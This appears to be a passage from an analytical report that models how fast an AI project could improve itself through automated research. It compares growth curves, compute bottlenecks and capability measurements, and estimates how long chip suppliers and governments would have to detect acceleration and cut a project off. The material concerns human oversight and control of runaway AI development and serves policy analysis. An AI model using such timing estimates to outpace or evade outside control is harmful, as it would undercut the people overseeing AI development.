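A month saved in detection, coordination or any other stage shortens the total lag by the same amount. While the lag exceeds the limit, however, shortening it may achieve nothing. A group of suppliers that cuts its lag from 30 months to 20 is still too late. If it cuts another three months, it arrives just before the project completes its tenth doubling.

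In this model, the time left before the limit is always 1/(1 − q) times the length of the next doubling, or about 4.2 times. The illustrative cutoff takes nine months after the alarm for the decision, coordination and depletion, so the alarm has to come while the next doubling will take at least 2.1 months, which is true until month ten. A government that waits until doublings take six weeks has just under six months left. Outsiders would find this estimate hard to use because they would have to measure a doubling time that the project has good reason to hide.

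### How much depends on s

The 19-month limit rests on s being 0.39. Other values give very different deadlines, even with the same first doubling of 4.5 months.

| s | q | Ten doublings (months) | Twenty doublings (months) | Limit (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 45 | 90 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 34 | 50 | 67 |
| 0.39 | 0.76 | 17.7 | 18.9 | 19 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

At s = 0.1, acceleration is mild enough that the number of doublings needed still matters, since ten extra doublings add almost 17 months. The twelve-month cutoff would take effect when the project is about seven times its original size, not much larger than with a constant doubling time. At s = 1, the cutoff can't arrive in time. With ten doublings to go, it comes too late once s exceeds about 0.67.

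Because s is the difference between two larger numbers, a modest error in either one changes the limit a lot. If β stayed the same, the limit would be 28 months with λ a tenth lower than 1.40 and 15 months with λ a tenth higher.

The value of λ is also open to question, because at 1.40, twice as many researchers get about 2.6 times as much done. Ord's version of the equation assumes that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, and Chan and colleagues also list duplication as a source of diminishing returns. Solomonoff argues that a machine twice the size might be more than twice as productive, which would put λ above 1, because its parts could have rapid access to everything the other parts know, while human scientists share ideas through slow speech and writing. This could be true of AI systems, but the estimates of λ come from human researchers.

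Suppose λ is really 1. If β stays at 1.01, s is slightly negative and progress doesn't accelerate. If β instead falls along with λ so that the ratio λ/β stays at about 1.39, s is 0.28 and the limit is 26 months instead of 19. This ratio, the returns to research effort r, is the more usual measure. It shows whether progress accelerates, but it isn't enough to calculate the deadline. It is also uncertain, and is below 1 in one of Ho and Whitfill's calculations, which allows for a shortage of computing power.

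An r below 1 would remove the limit, but it wouldn't necessarily give suppliers more time. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7, the first doubling takes a month, and each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before. Software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year, whereas the accelerating project in the running example grows 13-fold in twelve months.

The length of the first doubling therefore matters as much as whether later ones shrink. Chan and colleagues' calculation uses 4.5 months, which reflects progress with mostly human researchers. Forethought guesses that the doubling time might already be a month or two when AI systems first take over all the research. Every deadline in the model shrinks in proportion to the first doubling time. With s still at 0.39, a first doubling of two months gives a limit of 8.4 months, and one month gives 4.2, so the twelve-month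 cutoff would be too late in either case.

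## How much does the choice of growth curve move the deadline?

The 19-month limit depends on one formula, in which each doubling speeds up growth by the same factor. This growth is hyperbolic, meaning it reaches infinity at a finite date. But a project can also keep accelerating without such a date. Ord works out what separates the two cases and concludes that reaching infinity at a finite date is harder than recent economic models suggest.

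### A test for infinite growth

Ord starts from a more general equation, dA/dt = f(A), where A is the capability of the AI and f(A) is how fast it improves at that level. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times over all levels, from the starting level A₀ upwards, gives the time needed to reach infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

Capability becomes infinite at t* if the total is finite. Otherwise it never does, however fast it grows. The function f also has to stay above zero, because growth stops wherever f falls to zero.

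With f(A) = A, growth is exponential and A never reaches infinity. If A is raised to any power above 1, even 1.001, it reaches infinity in a finite time. Economists usually write f as a power of A, so in their models this happens whenever growth is faster than exponential. Other functions allow faster-than-exponential growth that never reaches infinity. With f(A) = A log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, but A stays finite at all times. This is double-exponential growth, in which the logarithm of A grows exponentially.

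Such growth could occur if A is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because they benefit slightly from one another's work. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form in 2003, partly because he found it hard to explain how infinite knowledge could come from a finite world. Ord considers it plausible but thinks duplicated work or harder ideas could easily slow growth to an exponential rate or slower.

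In the running example, the growth rate rises by about 31 per cent with each doubling. In a double-exponential version, it rises by a fixed amount instead. If the first two doublings still take 4.5 and 3.4 months, ten doublings take 22 months instead of 17.7, and twenty take 31 months instead of 18.9 (own calculation). Suppliers no longer face a date after which every response is too late, but if the project needs ten doublings, they gain less than five months.

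### Why the length of a generation matters

These equations treat improvement as continuous. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help to build the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and for AI it can be months. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also comes in steps, because the sound has to travel back to the microphone, but at a distance of 30 metres each step lasts about a tenth of a second, which people often don't notice.

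If generation time is fixed, growth can't reach infinity at a finite date, because only a finite number of generations fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose every generation takes 4.5 months and adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806, so the project passes the 1,024-fold mark after 18 months. The continuous version, with the same first doubling, would reach infinity after nine months (own calculation). The steps therefore at most double the deadline, and they make the end more abrupt. The project would be 42 times its original size at a cutoff in month 17 and 1,806 times at one in month 18.

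Ord's Singularity Theorem gives the exact requirement. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth generation and ΔAₙ the capability it adds. Capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

- the sum of all Tₙ is finite, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, and
- the sum of all ΔAₙ has no limit, so that the gains don't level off below some ceiling.

Capability A reaches infinity by a finite date only if generation times shrink fast enough, however large the gain per generation. If they fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their sum grows without limit, so A is finite at every date even if each generation multiplies it by 2^A. If they fall slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, their sum is finite, and A reaches infinity by a finite date even if the nth generation adds only 1/n.

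Doubling times can therefore be misleading. They depend on both the length of a generation and how much it improves the system:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(improvement factor).

In the example with squared gains, the doubling time falls from 4.5 months to 0.8 months over four generations, although every generation still takes 4.5 months. Someone who saw only the doubling times might expect infinite growth within weeks. The finite date in Solomonoff's example holds because faster computers also shorten the research. The 19-month limit holds only if AI progress shortens AI development in the same way, and the estimates behind it don't include generation times.

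Burtsev finds a similar constraint by adding a delay τ between an improvement and its effect on later research. However much research a project does, a small extra gain grows at a rate of at most ln(R)/τ, where R is the reproduction number for AI research. The delay in Burtsev's main scenarios is six months, so with R at 2, such a gain doubles at most once every six months.

### What happens when generations stop getting shorter

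Ord thinks developers are very unlikely to get generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can redesign the software tools around itself in seconds, but better training of the underlying model takes months, and a successor to EUV lithography would take decades. The fastest improvement loops affect only a small part of the system, so their gains would probably run out unless the slower loops kept up.

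If there is a shortest possible generation and each one improves the system by a constant factor, Ord expects an explosion to pass through four phases:

0. Human researchers drive ordinary exponential growth.
1. AI takes over more of the research and generations get shorter, so growth accelerates.
2. Generations reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
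3. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Chip design, the available algorithms or a shortage of training data could set the ceiling, possibly far below the theoretical limits of intelligence. But growth may reach that ceiling too late to help suppliers. In Burtsev's model, rising difficulty also ends self-amplification eventually, but in the fastest illustrative scenario the project first goes from human-level AI to superintelligence in less than half a year. Without feedback from AI to research, the same step takes 72 years.

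The table compares how long the project in the running example would take on different growth curves, all with a first doubling of 4.5 months (own calculation). The one-month minimum doubling time is an assumption, and it is also the minimum generation time if each generation doubles capability. In the last row, ideas get harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows.

| Growth curve | Ten doublings (months) | Twenty doublings (months) | Date of infinite growth (months) |
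|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 45 | 90 | none |
| Each doubling 0.76 times as long as the last | 17.7 | 18.9 | 19 |
| The same, but no doubling shorter than one month | 19 | 29 | none |
| Double-exponential growth | 22 | 31 | none |
| Diminishing returns (s = −0.2) | 91 | 454 | none |

With ten doublings to go, whether the project accelerates matters much more than which accelerating curve it follows. The three accelerating curves put the deadline between 17.7 and 22 months, so a twelve-month cutoff arrives in time on all of them and a two-year response is always too late. With twenty doublings to go, a two-year response would arrive in time if there were a one-month minimum or if growth were double-exponential.

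If doublings have a minimum length, a more distant finish line also adds more time. With a minimum of one month, the second ten doublings add ten months instead of five weeks. How much the minimum helps depends on its length. If no doubling could take less than two months, the first ten would take 25 months. A minimum of one week would make no difference to the first ten, since even the tenth takes about twelve days.

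As Ord points out, growth doesn't need to accelerate continuously to be dangerously fast. If automation made research ten times faster, the constant doubling time in the running example would fall from 4.5 months to 0.45, and the deadline would fall from 45 months to 4.5. The twelve-month cutoff would then be far too late.

### Limits on how many researchers can work at once

Automated research might also slow down because additional researchers stop being useful. In the growth equation, doubling the workforce always speeds up progress by the same proportion, so a large enough workforce could achieve any rate of progress. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that this is implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, build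 and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

Some of these limits come from experiments. A training run consists partly of computations that have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments side by side without making each one shorter. Others come from coordination, since a million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating one another's work and can combine their results. Trammell uses "parallelization technology" for whatever raises these limits, from faster chips to software that coordinates teams of AI agents. What happens after full automation depends on how quickly this technology improves:

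- If it improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard models still hold.
- If it improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than the workforce, growth still explodes, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

The last case resembles the second phase of Ord's explosion but has a different cause. AI systems doing research could start with a large advantage, because copies of the same model can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large but limited one-time improvement. Individual AI systems could also become better at choosing research directions, which would speed up progress without a larger workforce.

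Past growth is weak evidence about these limits because, in Trammell's reading, research has usually been short of researchers. One way to measure them would be to give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same task, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train, and the same amount of time to do it. If adding agents beyond a certain number stopped increasing progress, that number would indicate the limit for that task.

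### When computing power holds software back

The 19-month calculation assumes that a growing workforce can keep making progress with a fixed stock of chips. But researchers also need chips for experiments. Chan and colleagues say that limits on computing power and training data could slow software progress. How much a fixed stock of chips would slow it depends on whether more thinking can replace more experiments.

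Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, companies use about σ per cent more computing power per worker. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when software alone could produce explosive growth on fixed hardware. In the notation used here, the conditions are as follows:

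- If σ is above 1, researchers can replace experiments with better planning or smaller tests. Growth explodes if λ is greater than β, which is the condition s > 0 from before.
- If σ is exactly 1, computing power has a fixed weight γ in research. Growth then explodes only if (1 − γ)λ is greater than β.
- If σ is below 1, extra researchers eventually achieve almost nothing without more chips. Growth explodes only if β is negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as technology advances.

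Whitfill and Wu find the condition for σ below 1 fairly implausible, because it would mean that human researchers alone could have set off an explosion. The middle condition is also hard to meet. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, as in the running example, growth does not accelerate if the weight of computing power exceeds about 28 per cent (own calculation).

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Measured with raw computing power, σ is 2.58, which implies that computing power and labour readily replace each other. But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the largest models, which have grown too. With near-frontier experiments counted instead of raw computing power,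 σ is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Whether software progress alone can grow explosively depends on which estimate is right, and the data can't settle that. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments each company could run, which especially weakens the second estimate. The problem with the first estimate is that if raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the result, but it does.

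Even a severe shortage of chips helps suppliers only if it starts early. Suppose that research effort in the running example stops growing after five doublings, in month 14, because additional automated researchers have no chips to run experiments on. The remaining five doublings then take about 61 months, which moves the deadline from 17.7 months to 75. If effort stops growing only after eight doublings, the deadline moves only from 17.7 months to 19 (own calculation), because the workforce is by then large enough to finish the last two doublings quickly without growing further.

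### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Chips also limit how many automated researchers can work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this limit but leaves out the chips needed for experiments. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work each chip does on those tasks. More efficient AI isn't enough on its own because the tasks that still need people eventually limit progress, and neither is more capable AI, because the same chips have to cover more tasks.

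Tadepalli calculates a return to research for efficiency and another for capability, and growth explodes only if both are above 1. The return for efficiency is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Its central estimate is 1.07, with a 95 per cent range from 0.45 to 2.52. The return for capability measures how quickly automation raises the limit that the remaining human tasks place on research. It is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

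In 49 per cent of 200,000 simulated combinations of inputs, both returns exceed 1. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are uncertain and come from different periods. The finding that efficiency is the likelier obstacle is better supported, because its return is the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. Better data on how quickly efficiency improves would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether growth explodes, more than better data on all the other inputs combined.

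An efficiency return of 1.07 is just above the threshold, so it implies mild acceleration. If doubling research effort doubles the pace of research, and efficiency is the only limit, each doubling takes about 96 per cent as long as the last. Ten doublings then take 37 months, much closer to the 45 months of constant doubling than to 17.7 months. At the top of the range, with a return of 2.52, they take 13 months. At the bottom, they would take more than a thousand years on fixed hardware (own calculation), so the pace would depend on new chips instead.

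### Feedback through hardware

A project could overcome a shortage of chips if AI also helped to produce more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even if software progress wouldn't be enough by itself. In a simple simulation, fully automated software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere produce infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough.

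Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50 per cent chance that feedback through software alone would sustain acceleration. Its estimates are about 65 per cent for feedback through better chip technology and 80 per cent for feedback through greater chip production. These are judgements based on qualitative arguments, but they suggest that acceleration is most likely where a project depends most on outsiders. An embargo would interrupt only hardware feedback, so the suppliers' deadline depends mainly on software feedback, at least until the project can make its own chips.

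### Why early growth can't identify the curve

Ord warns that no finite set of observations can let outsiders work out which curve a project is on without strong assumptions about the curve's shape. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on every later level of capability, and a project that is slowing now may accelerate later, while an accelerating one may run into a limit.

Steadily rising growth rates don't imply that capability will become infinite at a finite date. If capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the one after and so on, growth is faster than exponential, but capability is still finite at every date. Such growth can still be dangerous, because capability would be more than 1,000 times its original level within 14 months (own calculation).

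The running example shows how late the difference may appear. With or without a one-month minimum, the project follows the same path for the first 15 months. At month 12 it is 13 times its original size on that path and about 12 times on the double-exponential curve, and measurements of AI capability are too rough to distinguish the two. By month 18 the project has grown about 1,900-fold without a minimum, 430-fold with one, and 107-fold on the double-exponential curve. Anyone who waited for this difference to appear would have used up most of the time available for a response.

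Estimates of the returns to research have a related weakness. They mostly come from periods when research effort and technology grew at fairly steady rates, and an explosion would be a sharp break from that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring returns outside steady growth as future work.

The same progress can appear to accelerate on one scale and not on another. Exponential growth in A, for example, looks linear on a logarithmic scale. Taking the logarithm doesn't change whether A reaches infinity at a finite date, because the logarithm becomes infinite at the same time. But some measures can reach infinity without the AI becoming infinitely capable. The average time between failures becomes infinite when a system stops making mistakes on a particular set of tasks, even if it remains poor at others. Ord thinks much the same is true of the time horizons published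 by the evaluation organisation METR, which measure how long a task AI can complete at a given success rate.

Ord suggests looking at how quickly generation times are falling and how much further they could fall, and proposes that governments might require leading developers to report generation times. These reports would be most useful alongside measurements of how much each generation improves on the last. If generation times stopped falling and the improvement per generation stayed constant, growth would probably have become exponential. Suppliers would still need to know how long each doubling takes, because at one doubling a month, the ten doublings would be complete before the twelve-month cutoff took effect.

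## What do measurements say about how fast AI is growing?

The running example depends on two measured inputs, a first doubling of 4.5 months and a shrink ratio of 0.76. Researchers track AI progress in several ways, including the length of the tasks AI can complete, its score across many benchmarks, and the computation it needs to reach a given performance. These quantities double at different rates. In the model, D stands only for the last of these, software efficiency, so a report that AI is "doubling every three months" can't be used directly in the formula.

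### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR's best-known measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that an AI system has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and AI agents are usually several times faster when they succeed.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how an AI agent's time horizon is measured. Contractors with about five years' experience attempt over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR defines the task's length as the average time of the contractors' successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to show how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

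A model can fail at tasks much shorter than its horizon or succeed at longer ones. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. Ten doublings would take almost six years at the first rate and two and a half at the second. The horizon estimates seem fairly robust to the choice of software tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, the new values generally fell within the old margins of error.

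METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. As Ord notes, the longest tasks in the set take people about 16 hours. A model that can do nearly all of them fails too rarely for METR to estimate the task length at which its success rate would drop to half. METR added the warning in May 2026 with its first entry for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so the measure has become least informative for the systems that matter most. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

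The faster doubling since 2024 is unlikely to be the start of self-improvement, because AI was not clearly helping engineers even a year after the speed-up began. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that early in 2025, estimates of how much AI helped engineers were not conclusively above zero, and an influential study found that it slowed them down. Ho and Whitfill suggest that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, may have accelerated progress in algorithms.

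METR also compared growth curves for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one. This is evidence against hyperbolic growth in the past, when people did nearly all the research, but only weak evidence about what happens once AI does it.

Software tasks are also unusually favourable to AI. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, including self-driving and computer use, though often with less reliable data. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Agents also do worse when tasks are messy, and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. A project that requires persuading officials or building a chip factory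 may therefore be much further from its goal than the software horizon suggests.

### What one index point means

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress on the index is better described as points gained than as doublings of the score.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates from Epoch's data that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training computation grows by a factor of e (2.72). Each doubling therefore adds about 4.5 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. That gap corresponds to about 3.6 doublings of effective compute, which is the quantity of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of its software (own calculation).

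An index that rises by the same number of points every year therefore indicates a constant doubling time, not a slowdown. If each doubling took 76 per cent as long as the last, the index would rise 31 per cent faster after every 4.5 points.

Ord gives chess as an example of the same effect. Programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen roughly linearly. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

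The time horizon is also an incomplete measure of intelligence. A system with the infinite horizon that Ord describes might still be poor at learning from few examples or at continuing to learn after training. Another system might solve much harder problems with less computation. Software efficiency has a similar limit, because even unlimited computing power might not produce good results in fields where no automatic test can tell good answers from bad ones.

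So the number of doublings and the doubling time have to come from the same measure. Ten doublings of a 16-hour horizon would give 16,384 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. Nobody knows whether that is more or less capability than 45 index points, and nobody can tell from either figure whether a project could defy its suppliers.

### How fast software is improving

Software efficiency is the closest match to D. Researchers usually estimate it by measuring how much less training computation a newer model needs to match an older one's performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects several estimates. The table shows them as doubling times (own calculation), alongside the one Chan and colleagues use.

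| What the estimate covers | Improvement per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of training, small models | 1.5 times | 20.5 |
| First stage of training, largest models | 2.5 times | 9.1 |
| First stage of training, 2024 estimate | 3 times | 7.6 |
| All software, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 6.6 |
| Training efficiency, Chan and colleagues | 6.3 times | 4.5 |
| All software, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 3.6 |

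The running example uses one of the faster values, which Chan and colleagues took from the research behind Epoch's index. With an initial doubling time of 7.6 months and the same shrink ratio, ten doublings would take 30 months instead of 17.7, so a two-year response would arrive in time.

The difference between small and large models matters to suppliers because some software improvements, such as the transformer, help much more when training runs are large. Part of what looks like better software may therefore depend on having more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which a project that stopped adding chips would eventually level off in capability, however good its algorithms became. Real software probably isn't that dependent on scale, but historical doubling times could still overstate how fast a project would improve if it couldn't buy more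 chips.

Trends in overall capability need a larger correction because they include hardware growth. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that half of recent progress came from more computing power and half from software. On that assumption, a horizon that doubles every three months would double every six months if the stock of chips stayed fixed (own calculation).

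### What the estimates of r can and can't settle

Ho and Whitfill estimate the returns to research effort, r, for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They use the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and compare its growth with growth in software efficiency.

The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean that progress accelerates after full automation. But Chan and colleagues report that two of the three 90 per cent intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values below 1. Only the interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1.

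Papers are a crude measure of effort, partly because they leave out the work of people who train models without publishing. Ho and Whitfill therefore also use data from OpenAI, where computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold and software efficiency about threefold. If computing power has a weight of two thirds in research and labour one third, r is about 0.96 (own calculation), very close to the threshold of 1.

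That figure assumes that computing power grows along with the workforce. If research needs both and computing power stays fixed, the relevant return is a third as large, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1. The reduction depends on how easily researchers can replace experiments with more thinking, and Whitfill and Wu found contradictory results on that question.

Other errors could make the estimates of r too high or too low. They could be too high because computing power grew throughout the period, and researchers may have credited software with gains that came from larger training runs. They could be too low because most leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, such as better use of tools. Research effort is also measured by counting researchers, but one brilliant researcher may be able to do what a thousand mediocre ones can't. If so, smarter AI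 would add more to research than the model accounts for.

Ho and Whitfill think that counting ideas borrowed from outside the leading companies would also raise the estimated return on research effort. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at those companies, so including it would lower the measured growth in total effort. The same progress would then imply a higher return.

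Calculating a deadline also requires separate values for λ and β. Ho and Whitfill say that the data can't determine these precisely, and they only hope that the ratio of the two, r, is more reliable. They also have just an average rate of software progress for each field, so they have to assume that progress was steady. The data therefore provide very little direct evidence about acceleration.

### Has the loop begun?

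AI now does much of the work at AI companies, according to their own figures. Claude completed 26 per cent of research work with only high-level supervision in August. Anthropic also reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

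None of these figures measures the pace of research. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI does all of it instantly, research becomes only twice as fast. Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Both figures are self-reported, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the fourfold figure very likely too high.

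There is also some evidence that AI is getting better at research decisions. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025. But Chan and colleagues point out that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

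*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines whether such gains are large enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in chips or human researchers. A 1 per cent gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points to Epoch's index. If each point makes research 15 per cent more productive, those 0.065 points raise research effort by about 1 per cent, which eventually makes software about another 1 per cent more efficient. If each point raises productivity by more than 15 per cent, each gain in efficiency leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates.

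A fourfold gain in productivity over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, an initial 1 per cent improvement would return only about 0.56 per cent. To reach the threshold, where it would return a full 1 per cent, staff would have had to become almost twelve times as productive over those 16 points (own calculation).

If that is right, a project cut off today couldn't yet accelerate by itself. With β at 1.01, as in the running example, each doubling after chips and staff stopped growing would take about 36 per cent longer than the one before (own calculation).

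The margin is less secure than it looks. The 9 per cent is an average, and the benefit per point is probably rising. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last nine of the 16 points, those points were already worth 15 per cent each. The threshold is also based on software efficiency and research effort both tripling every year. If software efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent and the loop may already be self-sustaining (own calculation).

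Other evidence suggests the opposite. Productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, spread over the same 16 points, would amount to only 2 to 4 per cent per point, below even the lower threshold. Research effort may also be growing by much more than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If that raised total effort sharply without a matching rise in software progress, the return to research is lower than assumed and the threshold is higher.

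The loop is probably not yet self-sustaining, but the evidence can't show how close it is. Chan and colleagues also conclude that the gains have not reached the threshold and that newer systems are likely approaching it. Because they rely on the same calculation, their agreement adds little evidence.

A brief acceleration could also be misleading. Suppose two parts of AI training each use half the computation, and AI finds a way to do one of them with almost no computation. Efficiency doubles, perhaps very quickly, but improving that part further can add little. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such episodes growth spurts and expects AI to help most where results are easy to check. Burtsev suggests measuring the feedback loop: how strongly AI feeds back into research, how well improvements carry over to the next system, how long each development cycle takes, and how fast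 further progress gets harder.

### A range for D and q

Estimates of software progress suggest that the first doubling takes roughly 3.6 to 7.6 months. To calculate the shrink ratio, q, the least speculative choice is to set λ at 1, which means that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. An r of 1.9 then gives a q of 0.72, and an r of 1.2 gives 0.89. If a fixed stock of chips holds research back as Ho and Whitfill's correction implies, even an r of 1.9 gives a q of 1.14, so each doubling takes longer than the last. The table shows how many months ten doublings would take (own calculation).

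| Shrink ratio q | First doubling 3.6 months | First doubling 4.5 months | First doubling 7.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 12 | 15 | 26 |
| 0.76 (running example) | 14 | 18 | 30 |
| 0.89 | 23 | 28 | 48 |
| 1 | 36 | 45 | 76 |
| 1.14 | 71 | 88 | 149 |

The deadline ranges from one year to more than twelve years. The twelve-month cutoff arrives in time in every case, though by less than two weeks in the fastest case. A two-year response would be too late in five of the fifteen cases. Better measurements of q would narrow the deadline more than better measurements of D, since the range of q changes the deadline almost sixfold while the range of D about doubles it.

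In August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave 8 per cent. In the running example, by contrast, the growth rate of software efficiency triples within 13 months of full automation (own calculation). The forecasts are compatible with the example if automation comes late or not at all. They also predate most of the evidence that AI is taking over research work.

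The range for D may also be too slow. Doublings may already be shorter by the time AI does all the research, and the estimates measure the cost of training a model, while the number of automated researchers a project can employ depends on the cost of running one. Chan and colleagues cite falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year in the price of running a model at a given level of performance, partly because of cheaper hardware. If running cost is the right measure of progress and software alone cuts it 15-fold each year, the first doubling takes about three months. With q at 0.76, the project would then finish its tenth doubling just as the twelve-month cutoff arrived.

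## How long do detection, decision and coordination take?

Three of the four delays in the running example are still illustrative: three months for detection, two for the decision and four for coordination. Recent events give some idea of how realistic these numbers are, if each stage has a clear start and end.

- **Detection** starts when the project begins to accelerate and ends when officials who could act believe that it has.
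- **The decision** starts with that warning and ends when at least one government adopts a binding measure.
- **Coordination** starts with that first measure and ends when enough suppliers have stopped their deliveries.

### Why acceleration is hard to see at first

In Burtsev's main scenarios, an improvement takes six months to affect later research, and this delay also limits how soon outsiders could notice self-amplification. If the reproduction number for AI research is 1.2, slightly above the threshold, a small extra gain takes at least 1.9 years to double. Outsiders who notice the gain only after five doublings would have to wait nine and a half years, or two and a half years if the reproduction number is 2 (own calculation).

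The six-month delay before improvements feed back into research is an assumption, and the time until outsiders notice is proportional to it. If the delay were one month, outsiders would notice after 19 months with a reproduction number of 1.2 and after five months with a reproduction number of 2.

Slow amplification also does less harm. The 17.7-month deadline in the running example assumes that improvements feed back at full strength and without delay from the first day, so a modeller who assumes a slow start that outsiders can't see should also assume a later deadline.

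Even so, feedback can bring human-level AI much sooner without an obvious takeoff. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the reproduction number rises modestly above 1 and falls back well before AI reaches human level, yet human-level AI arrives after 12.9 years instead of 24.

Outsiders who watch each company separately could also miss the threshold. Burtsev shows that companies that use one another's improvements can together amplify progress even if none could alone. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own research, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's. The pair's combined number is 1.1, above the threshold of 1, although each company alone is below it (own calculation).

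### Early warnings and false alarms

Outsiders have to choose how much evidence they need before they raise the alarm. They will often be wrong if they act on little evidence, but they may be too late if they wait until they are certain.

Suppose inspectors measure the pace of software progress every three months with a standard error of 30 per cent of the normal pace, which would be precise by current standards. In the accelerating version of the running example, the true pace would be about 9, 31, 66 and 126 per cent above normal in the first four quarters. The table compares three possible triggers (own calculation). The cutoff takes effect nine months after the alarm, and the project completes its tenth doubling after 17.7 months.

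| Trigger | Alarm (month) | Cutoff takes effect (month) | False alarms expected in five normal years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading at least 25% above normal | 6 | 15 | 4 |
| One reading at least 50% above normal | 9 | 18 | 1 |
| Two readings in a row at least 50% above normal | 12 | 21 | 0.04 |

Only the most sensitive trigger goes off early enough, and it produces almost one false alarm a year. Choosing a trigger would be harder in practice, because the alarm dates are calculated as if the acceleration began at the start of a quarter and there were no measurement errors after that.

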